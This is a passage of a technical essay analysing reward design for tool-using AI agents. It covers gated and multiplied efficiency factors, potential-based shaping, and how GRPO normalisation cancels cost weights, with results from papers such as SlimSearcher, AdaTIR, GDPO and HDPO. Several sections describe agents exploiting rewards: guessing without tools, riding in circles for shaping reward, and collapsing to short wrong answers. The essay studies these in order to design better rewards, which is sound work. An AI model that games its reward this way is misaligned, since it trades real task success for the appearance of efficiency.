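Guessing earns a higher average reward than making the tool calls under the sum, but a lower one under the product. Even under the sum, every right answer earns more than every wrong one, because a right answer always gets more than 1 and a wrong answer at most 1. Guessing still has the higher average there because it gets the full tool factor whether or not the answer is right.

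The product has its own weakness when the correctness reward also includes a small reward for well-formed output, as it does in some designs. A wrong but well-formed answer then has a positive reward, and the tool factor applies to it too. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because the gap between right and wrong answers stays large. That holds with their cap of three or four calls, but it might not on longer tasks. For example, if format is worth 0.2 and the minimum is 2 calls, a right answer after 40 calls gets 1.2 × 0.149, or about 0.18, while a wrong answer after 2 calls gets 0.20.

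### Fixed budgets and steeper factors

The yardstick doesn't have to come from the agent's successes. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, train one model both to write small tools and to use them. When it uses a tool to answer a question, it has at most five turns, and a correct answer earns 2 × η(ρ), where ρ is the fraction of those turns it used:

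η(ρ) = 1 − 0.6ρ, if ρ is at most 0.5

η(ρ) = the larger of 0.3 and 0.7 × (1 − 2(ρ − 0.5))², if ρ is above 0.5

For one to five turns, this gives factors of 0.88, 0.76, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.30. According to the paper's text, the floor of 0.3 takes effect at about 83% of the budget, but the formula as printed reaches it at 67%. Tam and colleagues added the floor so that being correct would always increase the reward, even at the turn limit.

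With a fixed budget, one quick lucky guess doesn't change the reward for other attempts. But the budget doesn't adjust for difficulty. An answer to a question that needs three turns gets at most 45% of the full reward, whereas OTC-PO would give the full reward to an answer that used the minimum number of calls. A single budget was sensible for Tam and colleagues because their training tasks were puzzles and calculations that a good tool solves in a turn or two, but research questions vary far more in how many turns they need.

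Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, went back to the cheapest correct trajectory, for web agents that may need dozens of rounds of tool calls. Their reward has three factors:

reward = correctness gate × tool factor × token factor

The gate is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each of the other factors, the code takes the lowest value among the correct trajectories in the group and computes the relative excess:

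δ = (cost − lowest cost) ÷ lowest cost

factor = 2e^(−δ) ÷ (e^(−δ) + 1)

The resulting factor falls much faster than OTC-PO's:

| Calls, relative to the cheapest success | OTC-PO tool factor | SlimSearcher tool factor |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| 4 times | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 7.5 times | 0.36 | 0.003 |

A correct trajectory with twice the minimum number of calls and twice the minimum number of tokens earns 0.54 × 0.54, or 0.29. At 7.5 times the minimum number of calls, a right answer earns almost the same reward as a wrong one. The problem is worse when one trajectory guesses correctly without making any calls. Xie and colleagues add a tiny constant, such as 10⁻⁸, to the lowest count to avoid dividing by zero, so the excess for any correct trajectory that did make calls is at least about 100 million, and its tool factor is effectively zero. Unless the code handles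 this case separately, a researched right answer then earns effectively the same reward as a wrong one.

Because the baseline comes from the current group, an attempt's reward also depends on the agent's other attempts. If every correct trajectory made four times as many calls as necessary, they would all get a tool factor of 1, and the agent would have no incentive to make fewer calls until one attempt happened to be shorter.

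Xie and colleagues trained the same model again without the correctness gate. BrowseComp, in the table below, tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, and XBench-DeepSearch tests open-ended search.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with gate | Rounds | Accuracy without gate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 69.9% | 20.13 | 13.6% | 0.07 |
| BrowseComp | 32.8% | 47.22 | 0.7% | 0.20 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 77.0% | 10.87 | 44.0% | 1.42 |
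| HLE | 27.8% | 19.51 | 12.4% | 1.17 |

The model almost stopped using tools and answered immediately. This result is weak evidence about whether gating is better than subtraction. Removing the gate from a product leaves only the two efficiency factors, so the reward no longer depends on correctness. With subtraction, a correct answer would still earn 1 before the penalty. The experiment shows that training an agent only for brevity makes it brief. A fair comparison would need a second run that subtracts a penalty of similar strength.

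**Mixed designs.** A gate doesn't require multiplication. *FrogNano* (2026), on a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, subtracts a penalty from successful trajectories only. The agent can write N tokens for free, and beyond that a success with n tokens earns

1 − α × ln(n ÷ N)

The count includes reasoning and tool calls but not what the tools return. Because of the logarithm, each doubling beyond the free amount lowers the reward by 0.69α. A run that solves the task but hits a limit on turns, time or context gets 0.5. If α were 0.2, a completed solution would score below 0.5 only if it used more than about 12 times the free amount, so finishing within the limits would nearly always give a higher reward.

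Like OTC-PO, *LightSearcher* (2025) records the fewest calls that produced a sufficiently accurate answer. Its tool term decays exponentially for calls beyond that number. Unlike OTC-PO, it adds the tool term to the accuracy term in a weighted sum. It penalizes excess calls only on questions the model could answer from its own knowledge, which spares the questions where a search is most likely to be necessary.

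### What gating does and doesn't protect

Xie and colleagues write that their gate ensures the model "never prioritizes brevity over accuracy". This is true when comparing any two trajectories, as long as the efficiency factors stay above zero, because a correct answer then always scores higher than an incorrect one. But training maximises the average reward over many attempts, which an agent can raise by being more efficient as well as by being correct more often.

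Compare two agents under a gated reward:

| | Success rate | Average factor on successes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick agent | 80% | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Careful agent | 90% | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Every right answer still beats every wrong one. The reward nevertheless prefers the quick agent, which fails twice as often.

The break-even rule for a multiplied reward explains this. If one more call changes the chance of success from p to p′ and the factor from g to g′, it pays when p′g′ > pg, or

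p′ ÷ p > g ÷ g′

Under multiplication, a call has to raise success by a fixed proportion, rather than by a fixed number of percentage points as under subtraction. With the minimum held at 2 calls, going from 2 to 4 under OTC-PO increases the expected reward only if success rises by more than about 15%, for example from 80% to over 92%. SlimSearcher's tool factor requires a rise of 86% for the same doubling, such as from 50% to 93%. Under that factor, an agent that already succeeds more than 54% of the time can't gain from the doubling, because it would need a success rate above 100%.

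The proportional rule helps on hard tasks. In the earlier research example, plain subtraction made giving up the best policy, because 40 calls incurred a penalty of 0.8 and raised the chance of success only from zero to 40%. If the penalty applies only to successes, the expected reward is 0.4 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.08, so trying is better than giving up.

The drawback of the gate is that the other 60% incur no penalty for their calls. An agent that makes 100 useless calls on an impossible task gets the same zero as one that recognises after three that the task is impossible. In the GAIA trajectory that Ye and colleagues analyse, the agent used all 20 of its calls and never opened the link it needed, yet a gated reward would not penalise the repeated searches. Subtracting cost from the reward would penalise them, though penalties on wrong answers cause other problems once GRPO turns rewards into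 advantages.

**The theorem behind the claim.** Wang and colleagues say that their reward preserves accuracy, and take the argument from Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. That paper is about the length of a model's reasoning and involves no tools. Its reward is

correct × (1 − α × s)

where s lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the length of an answer compared with the model's other correct answers to the same prompt. Since α is below 1, a right answer always earns something. Arora and Zanette prove that the model with the highest possible reward has an accuracy of 100%.

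The proof assumes that every prompt has at least one correct response and that the model can assign any probability to any response. The best policy then puts all the probability on the shortest correct response to each prompt. Moving probability to a wrong response can only lower the reward, so accuracy never suffers. But these assumptions remove the conflict that makes cost terms difficult, because a model that can answer every prompt correctly with certainty doesn't need to check anything. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that faces an unfamiliar question and has to decide whether another search is worthwhile when its current answer might be wrong.

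Arora and Zanette say their setting is highly simplified, and their experiments show large savings in tokens at the expense of some accuracy. With α = 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model cut its reasoning on a set of mathematics problems from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lost 1% in accuracy. With α = 0.2, it went from 14,000 to 9,000 tokens on harder competition problems and lost 2%. At α = 0.4 accuracy fell further, which they attribute to the answers shrinking too quickly for the model to adapt.

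A floor under the factor limits how much accuracy an agent can give up for savings. With α = 0.2, every right answer earns at least 0.8. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time then averages at least 0.72, so another agent must succeed more than 72% of the time to beat it. With the floor of 0.3 in Tam and colleagues' reward, that threshold drops to 27%. OTC-PO has no explicit floor, but a cap of four searches keeps its factor at 0.5 or higher. SlimSearcher's factors can fall almost to zero, so a large enough saving can outweigh almost any loss of accuracy.

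### Shaping rewards that cancel out

The rewards above all change which agent scores best, whereas an older technique adds rewards along the way without changing that. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the technique, takes its motivating example from Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

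Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how promising the state is. The added reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose value. With no discounting, γ is 1. Riding away from the goal then costs exactly what riding towards it paid, and a full circle earns nothing.

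The same cancellation happens over a whole trajectory. Take the perfume question with γ = 1, and let the potential be 0.1 at the start, 0.5 once the agent knows the singer, 0.9 once it knows the birthplace, and 0 after it has answered. An agent that searches twice and then answers gets a total shaping reward of 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.1. An agent that guesses at once gets 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. An agent that makes 15 searches also gets −0.1, because each potential in between is added once and subtracted once. Every trajectory loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In *HarnessMDP* (2026), the formula for language-model agents is that the shaped objective equals the task objective minus a constant, the average potential at the start.

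Klassen notes that the result holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, no other form of added reward is sure to preserve the best policy.

**Why a charge per call doesn't cancel.** A designer might try to write the call penalty as a potential, with Φ = −λ × (calls so far). Each call then lowers the potential by λ, and the agent loses λ, as intended. But with γ = 1 the potential has to be zero at the end. After k calls, the final step takes it from −λk back to 0 and pays the agent λk, which refunds the whole charge:

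| λ = 0.01 | 2 searches | 15 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Charges during the run | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Refund at the end | +0.02 | +0.15 |
| Total with refund | 0 | 0 |
| Total without refund | −0.02 | −0.15 |

With the refund, the agent has no reason to search less. Without it, the total depends on how many calls the agent made, so the charge changes which policy is best. *Length Value Model* (2026) makes the same distinction for text length: "A direct length penalty changes what the policy is asked to optimize." A designer who wants fewer calls has to change the goal, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay as accurate.

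Shaping can still help the agent learn which calls are useful. *TACO* (2026) tests what the model would answer before and after a tool call, and treats the change in correctness as a potential difference. If correctness is 1 or 0, a call scores 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for making a right one wrong, and 0 for no change in correctness. This gives credit to particular tool calls, which a single grade at the end doesn't do. But a redundant search scores 0, so discouraging it takes a separate penalty. The invariance theorem applies only loosely, because TACO adds its signal at the level of whole trajectories and then normalises it with GRPO. The paper calls the theorem a soundness argument, not an end-to-end guarantee. *Length Value Model* adds the condition that the potential stay fixed while the agent trains.

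*SHAPE* (2026) breaks the invariance on purpose, because the original objective ignores how much compute the model uses. It trains models to reason in segments and makes the discount factor smaller for longer segments. Suppose a long segment has a discount factor of 0.95 and makes no progress, so that the potential Φ stays the same. The shaping term is then 0.95Φ − Φ, or −0.05Φ. This lowers the reward by 0.005 early on, when the potential is 0.1, and by 0.045 when the model is nearly sure of its answer and the potential is 0.9. The penalty is therefore nine times higher when the model is merely rechecking than when it is still exploring. *SHAPE* includes a proof that correct solutions of any length earn more than incorrect ones. A gate gives the same pairwise guarantee, but under either method a model that is right slightly less often can still earn a higher average reward if its correct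 solutions are short enough.

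## How the training algorithm changes the balance

The break-even rule holds only if training uses the reward as the designer wrote it. GRPO instead trains on advantages, which it scales by dividing by the group's standard deviation. This division changes the exchange rate from one group to the next, and in some groups it cancels λ entirely.

### When every attempt succeeds

Suppose four attempts at the perfume question all give the right answer, after 2, 4, 6 and 8 searches, and the reward is 1 − λ × calls.

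| Searches | Reward, λ = 0.01 | Advantage | Reward, λ = 0.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | +1.34 | 0 | +1.34 |
| 4 | 0.96 | +0.45 | −1 | +0.45 |
| 6 | 0.94 | −0.45 | −2 | −0.45 |
| 8 | 0.92 | −1.34 | −3 | −1.34 |

Raising λ fifty-fold spreads the rewards fifty times as far apart, but it also raises their standard deviation fifty-fold, from 0.022 to 1.118. So λ drops out, and what remains is

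advantage = −(calls − mean calls) ÷ standard deviation of calls

The two values of λ produce the same training update, even though under the break-even rule a search must raise the success rate by at least one percentage point to be worthwhile at one value and by at least fifty at the other.

*TAR* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any penalty in a group with equal correctness rewards. The cancellation is slightly inexact because training code usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 0.0001, the advantages in the table halve only when λ falls to about 0.000045.

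The size of the saving also cancels. If four correct attempts make 4, 4, 4 and 5 calls, the last one gets an advantage of −1.73, a stronger push than the attempt with 8 searches got above. If the reward penalizes time, a group of correct attempts that differ only by server delays would produce full-size updates from noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that the noise in GRPO's update for a task has a lower bound that grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. *TAP* (2026), which is about penalties for unsafe actions, shows that a single outlier in a group of G gets an advantage of at most √(G − 1) in size, however large the penalty. For a group of four, that limit is the same 1.73.

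In a group with both right and wrong answers, λ keeps most of its influence. In the original perfume group, A and B were right after 2 and 15 searches, and C and D were wrong. At λ = 0.01, A's advantage is +1.13 and B's is +0.86, so 13 extra searches lower B's advantage by 0.28. If C and D had also been right, with the same numbers of searches, A would get +0.51 and B −1.70. The same 13 searches would then lower B's advantage by 2.21, about eight times as much. As an agent improves, more of its groups are all correct, so the pressure to use fewer searches rises during training even though λ stays the same.

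This can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose a guess answers a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, two searches always give the right answer, and the agent currently guesses on half its attempts. At λ = 0.01, searching earns 0.98 and guessing earns 0.75 on average, so training should favour searching. But in some groups every attempt happens to be correct, and there the guesses get the positive advantages. The table shows averages over all possible groups for a very small λ, and its last column gives the sum of the advantages of the attempts that searched.

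| Attempts per group | Groups with every answer right | Average push towards searching |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | −0.51 |
| 8 | 34% | −0.13 |
| 16 | 12% | +1.78 |

With four or eight attempts per group, this agent learns to guess under almost any penalty for searching, however small. Without the penalty, or without the division by the standard deviation, it would learn to search at every group size.

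Experiments with weak penalties are consistent with this, though they don't isolate the cause. Xu, Wei and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. When rewarded only for accuracy, the model searched on 95.5% of questions and got 55.2% right. An earlier method, MMSearch-R1, subtracts 0.1 from the reward for any correct answer that used a search. This penalty cut searching to 45.3% and accuracy to 53.7%.

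Since lowering the weight does so little, Xu, Wei and colleagues change which searches incur the penalty. For each correct answer, the model computes the likelihood of that answer with and without the preceding transcript. If removing the transcript lowers the average likelihood per token by less than 15%, the search counts as weakly supported and the reward falls. With this change, the model searched on 75.9% of questions and reached 55.6% accuracy. However, this is only a rough test of whether a search was needed. When the team had models answer again without the transcript, accuracy fell by 55 to 60 percentage points even on trajectories below the 15% threshold, so many of the penalised searches had been necessary.

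A simpler repair is to set a minimum for the denominator. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), an Alibaba report on an agent that operates phones, does this so that the cost weight still has an effect in groups where every attempt succeeds. With an illustrative minimum of 0.1, the lowest-cost attempt in the first table would get +0.30 at λ = 0.01 and still +1.34 at λ = 0.5.

### Negative advantages for correct answers

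Two of the four correct attempts in that first table got negative advantages, so the update makes them less likely. Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, call this sign reversal and blame it for unstable training. Their agents solve mathematics problems with the help of a Python tool. The penalty applies only to correct trajectories, and only on problems that more than a fifth of the group solved:

penalty = −λ × sin(π/2 × calls ÷ maximum calls)

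The gate protects hard problems and failed attempts, but not costly successes.

A correct answer can get a negative advantage even when other answers in the group are wrong. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had described the same effect for the length of a model's reasoning. In its example, three of six answers are correct, and a length penalty changes their rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The third answer's advantage falls from 1 to −0.17. Under a gated reward, a correct answer's advantage is negative whenever its reward is below the average for the whole group, including failures. If half the attempts succeed, this happens when the answer's reward is less than half the average for successes. If 15 of 16 succeed, a reward a little over 6% below that average is enough.

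Fang and Sun's correction computes two advantages, one from correctness and one from the penalty, and limits the second by the first:

advantage = accuracy advantage + correct × β × clipped efficiency advantage

The clip keeps the efficiency advantage between −(δ × |accuracy advantage| + η) and the same amount above zero. They set β to 0.9, δ to 0.99 and η to 0.0001. Suppose two of four attempts are right, with 1 and 4 calls out of a maximum of 4. Both have an accuracy advantage of +1. Their efficiency advantages are −0.09 and −1.60, and the clip cuts the second to −0.99. The totals are +0.92 and +0.11, so the costly success still gets a small push upwards. (Even the cheap one loses a little, because the two wrong attempts enter the efficiency average with a penalty of zero, as if they had cost nothing.)

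When every attempt is right, the accuracy advantage is zero and the clip leaves only η. The largest possible signal is then 0.9 × 0.0001, or 0.00009, compared with 1.34 under plain GRPO. Fang and Sun say this allows correct answers to be ranked by efficiency without destabilising training. In practice, the cost term has almost no effect on problems the agent has mastered, so almost all the saving has to come from groups with some failures.

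It did save calls, so those groups were evidently enough. In a comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the version without the clip broke down near step 1,100 after its gradients exploded, and it ended slightly less accurate with fewer calls. Fang and Sun attribute the explosion to trajectories with abnormal call counts. That comparison capped calls at one, so no count could be extreme, but a correct attempt that made a call would still get a normalized advantage of −3.87 if the other 15 attempts in its group were correct without one. The clipped version also applied less pressure overall. Using a smaller λ without the clip couldn't have controlled for this, because λ cancels in these groups.

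GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so when every attempt in a group is correct, any reward that favors the more efficient attempts must give the less efficient ones negative advantages. The negative sign is not itself a fault, because an agent can't learn to make fewer calls without becoming less likely to produce long successful trajectories.

Li and colleagues disagree, arguing that a long correct answer should receive a weaker positive signal but never a negative one. Their method weights correct answers only relative to each other. On a set of school mathematics problems, it cut the length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 77% and reduced performance by 1.1%, compared with 68% and 4.3% for the next best method.

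The two positions are close because adding the same constant to every advantage doesn't change the update on average. Advantages of +0.9 and +0.1 therefore favour the cheaper answer as much as +0.4 and −0.4 do. In a single update, though, positive advantages move probability towards right answers the model gave, while a negative advantage moves it away from a right answer and partly towards answers outside the group, which may be wrong. This risk is small for an agent that nearly always succeeds and larger for one that succeeded in that group by luck.

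Saving calls seems to require some negative advantages, but these can be too large. A reward difference of 0.03 shouldn't produce an advantage of −1.34. AdaTIR's clip fixes the size but goes too far in all-correct groups, where a limit of 0.1 or 0.2 would keep some incentive to save calls. Nobody in this comparison tested such a limit.

### Normalising each reward separately

A second problem arises whenever GRPO normalises a sum of rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows this with two trajectories and two rewards, such as correctness and brevity, that are each 0 or 1.

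| Total rewards of the two trajectories | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

In the second row, one trajectory is both correct and short and the other is neither, yet GRPO gives it no more credit than a trajectory that managed only one of the two. GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results, with a weight on each:

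advantage = w₁ × normalised reward 1 + w₂ × normalised reward 2

A last step rescales these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO doesn't distinguish every combination of rewards. Liu and colleagues also consider three trajectories that each total 1, two of which earned only the first reward and one only the second. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, although Liu and colleagues write that the advantages would be nonzero. Each trajectory has exactly one of the two rewards, so its two normalised values cancel.

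Their first experiment trained small models to call tools, with one reward for the right call, one for the right format, and no cost term. The figures are averages over five runs on a function-calling benchmark.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
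| 3 billion, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Simply dropping the division is a risky way to restore λ, because the model in the second row never learned the format.

The mathematics experiment is closer to a trade between correctness and token use. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, whether or not the answer was correct. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a hard school competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

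| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but all three ended less accurate than they started. The two methods were closer on the easier benchmarks, where GRPO was sometimes ahead.

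**An easy reward can dominate even when its weight is lowered.** A model can shorten an answer more easily than it can get one right. Models trained with GRPO and GDPO both earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and their accuracy fell over the same period. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit.

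Gating the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it worked better. GDPO then reached 57.7% on AIME, above the untrained model, with 12.3% of answers over the limit, while GRPO reached 53.3% with 29.2% over. Lowering the weight now steadily allowed more long answers, as expected. A designer who tunes λ on an ungated reward may therefore see no effect over a wide range of values and then a sudden change.

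When every attempt in a group is correct, the correctness part of GDPO's advantage is zero, and the cost part is w times the normalised cost. For attempts with 2, 4, 6 and 8 searches and w = 0.1, the advantages are +0.13, +0.04, −0.04 and −0.13. The weight still affects these advantages because GDPO applies it after dividing by the group's standard deviation. But a group with 4, 4, 4 and 5 calls gets advantages as large as one with 4, 4, 4 and 40, so w doesn't set a fixed penalty per call. If every attempt in the batch were correct, the batch's standard deviation would be proportional to w, so the final rescaling would cancel the weight.

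*Qwen-Planner-Agent* objects that separate normalisation can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two of four attempts are right, with 4 and 5 calls, and the two wrong ones made 4 calls each. With equal weights and no gate, the right answer with 5 calls gets 1 − 1.73 = −0.73, while the wrong answers get −1 + 0.58 = −0.42, so one extra call outweighs being right. Subtracting 0.01 per call instead would keep both right answers ahead of the wrong ones.

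In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) reports trying a similar scheme on a small search agent, but distinguishes it from NVIDIA's. The scheme normalised five rewards separately, including one for cost, and none of its four variants beat a single gated sum. Verma's explanation is that the rewards weren't independent: an agent that searches well also supports its answers better and spends more, so the separate signals partly cancelled. One variant crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against the general idea.

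### Comparing efficiency only among successes

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, combine the gate with separate normalisation, in a method called Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO). They start from what looks like the opposite complaint to the one in *TAR*. If α is the weight on tool efficiency in a summed reward, they show that for small α

advantage ≈ accuracy advantage + a term proportional to α

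so that a mild penalty gets lost beside the differences in accuracy. Both results are right, about different groups. The derivation divides by the standard deviation of the accuracy rewards, which is zero when every attempt succeeds. A small penalty is therefore weak in mixed groups and has full force in all-correct ones. No single value of λ gives the same pressure in both.

HDPO computes two advantages. The accuracy channel uses a reward of 0.9 for the right answer and 0.1 for the right format, and normalises it over all attempts as GRPO does. The efficiency channel gives a correct attempt

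tool reward = 1 ÷ (calls + 1)

and normalises this over the correct attempts only. If fewer than two are correct, there is nothing to compare and the efficiency advantage is zero. Leaving the failures out matters. If they counted as zeros, they would pull the mean down, and even a wasteful success would look efficient.

Training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses, with weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for efficiency. In the original perfume group, A and B have accuracy advantages of about +1 and efficiency advantages of +1 and −1, so their combined advantages are roughly +1.15 and +0.85. If four attempts are all correct with 2, 4, 6 and 8 searches, the weighted advantages are +0.24, +0.01, −0.10 and −0.15, which is the kind of moderate signal that AdaTIR's clip removes.

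A correct attempt can still get a negative total advantage. When 15 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an accuracy advantage of only about 0.26. If one of them made more calls than the other 14 correct attempts, which all made the same number, its efficiency advantage is −3.74 and its weighted total is about −0.30.

Early in training, when few groups contain two successes, the accuracy channel provides nearly all of the training signal. The efficiency channel becomes active as the model improves, without an explicit schedule. Yan and colleagues kept only training questions on which eight trial attempts gave a mix of right and wrong answers, which left roughly 5,000, so all-correct groups should have been uncommon at first.

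They trained Metis, an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can run code or search for text and pictures. Its rate of tool use was 2%, compared with 98% for standard GRPO. The team varied the efficiency weight on five benchmarks:

| Efficiency weight | V* Bench | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | CharXiv reasoning | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard GRPO) | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
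| 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

At 0.15, the model was more accurate than standard GRPO on all five while hardly using its tools. Yan and colleagues conclude that needless tool calls add noise that hurts accuracy. That is plausible for questions a model can mostly answer from the picture. Before any of this training, the same model already scored 86.4 on V* Bench without tools. The result is weaker evidence about research tasks, where the answer isn't in the prompt.

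The table also doesn't test the central claim, because it compares HDPO with a reward that has no cost term rather than with the summed reward HDPO is meant to replace. A gated sum might have done equally well. HDPO is also still sensitive to the weight, since raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 lost up to 3.7 points.

### Length penalties on wrong answers

All of these methods, at least in their better versions, exempt wrong answers from the penalty. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when wrong answers are penalized too. They penalized the length of a model's reasoning, and the model used no tools. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with 11 reward designs, changing only the reward, for 1,200 steps with groups of 16. In the main comparison, every design gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and a weight β set the length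 penalty on wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 and the average number of tokens. Before this training, the model scored 88.8% with an average of 5,553 tokens.

| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
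| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Every run with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. Of the two runs that penalised only correct answers, one collapsed and the other held 84.4% accuracy with 59% fewer tokens. But on the harder OlympiadBench, that run's accuracy fell from 55.3% before training to 33.2%.

Lee and colleagues propose two pathways, the first of which involves wrong answers. In a mixed group, a longer wrong answer scores slightly below a shorter one, which over many steps pushes the model towards short wrong answers. In a group where every answer is wrong, only length differs, so β cancels just as λ did and the shortest answer gets a large positive advantage. The model learns to stop sooner, fails more often, and produces more groups in which every answer is wrong.

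The second pathway involves correct answers and needs no penalty on failures. When every answer in a group is correct, the shortest always receives a full-sized advantage, however small the differences in length have become. If a run shortens its correct answers too much, accuracy drops. Chance events early in training determine whether that happens, which would explain why two runs of the same design ended so differently.

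Advantages in such groups stay bounded as lengths become similar, although the paper says they diverge to infinity. In its example of two wrong answers, the advantage is always 1 in size, and the upper limit from *TAP* is 3.87 for a group of 16. The danger is that the update stays the same size even when the differences in length become too small to be more than noise.

There is a more serious difficulty with the first pathway. The printed reward for a wrong answer is

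−β × (1 − length ÷ maximum length)

which is −β for an empty answer and zero for one of maximum length. It penalises short failures, whereas the analysis assumes a penalty that grows with length. If the formula has a misprint, the explanation can stand. If the code follows it, the penalty pushed against the collapse, and the brevity bonus that all these runs shared is the likelier cause. The table leans that way. The second run with β = 0 and the run with β = 0.01 are almost indistinguishable up to step 800, and the largest β collapsed last. Another design in the study, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer a flat −1 according to its printed formula, and it collapsed too.

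The clearest test of a penalty on long failures subtracts 0.3 × length ÷ maximum length from every answer's reward. It ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens, which is consistent with the first pathway, but a single run can't distinguish it from the second.

Lee and colleagues' own design, the Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward (ACOER), has three remedies:

- Wrong answers get no length penalty.
- The yardstick for brevity is 85% of a running average of correct lengths, with a minimum of 512 tokens, in place of a fixed maximum. A fixed maximum would keep paying for further cuts at the same rate.
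- The weight on brevity starts at 0.02. It grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and shrinks by 5% when accuracy has dropped by more than two percentage points.

ACOER scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, a 62% reduction, and matched the untrained model on OlympiadBench. The reduction came with a drop in accuracy from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale.

The third remedy is weaker than it looks because, as noted at the start of this section, the weight on brevity cancels in an all-correct group. Lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01 can therefore help only in mixed groups, not in the all-correct groups where the second pathway operates. The moving yardstick also favors answers shorter than the current average at every stage until the yardstick reaches its minimum. As printed, the bonus is undefined for an answer more than about 2% longer than average, so the code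 must limit it in some way the formula doesn't show.

A single run without a collapse is weak evidence that a design prevents collapse. If a correct-only reward collapses half the time, as one collapse in two runs suggests, then a design with no protection would also get through a single run half the time. ACOER's reported result is a single run. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they used few seeds and only one model size, and report that each run took 48 GPU-hours. They also count collapses in 8 of 8 designs with continuous penalties on wrong answers and in 1 of 6 others. These counts cover 14 designs in total, so some designs must appear more than once.

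The result does not carry over directly to tool calls. Two reasoning texts almost never have the same length, so a length penalty ranks the responses in almost every group where all of them are wrong. Call counts are small whole numbers that often tie, and a group of failures with equal counts produces no update. But an agent can stop calling tools all at once, while reasoning usually shortens gradually.

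## Setting the exchange rate between success and cost

Even if the training algorithm doesn't distort the cost term, someone still has to choose the exchange rate, λ. Developers usually do this by trial and error. They pick a value, train an agent, measure how often it succeeds and how many calls it makes, and then try another value. Each attempt requires a training run, and some combinations of success and cost may be unreachable at any value of λ.

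### An agent that no fixed weight selects

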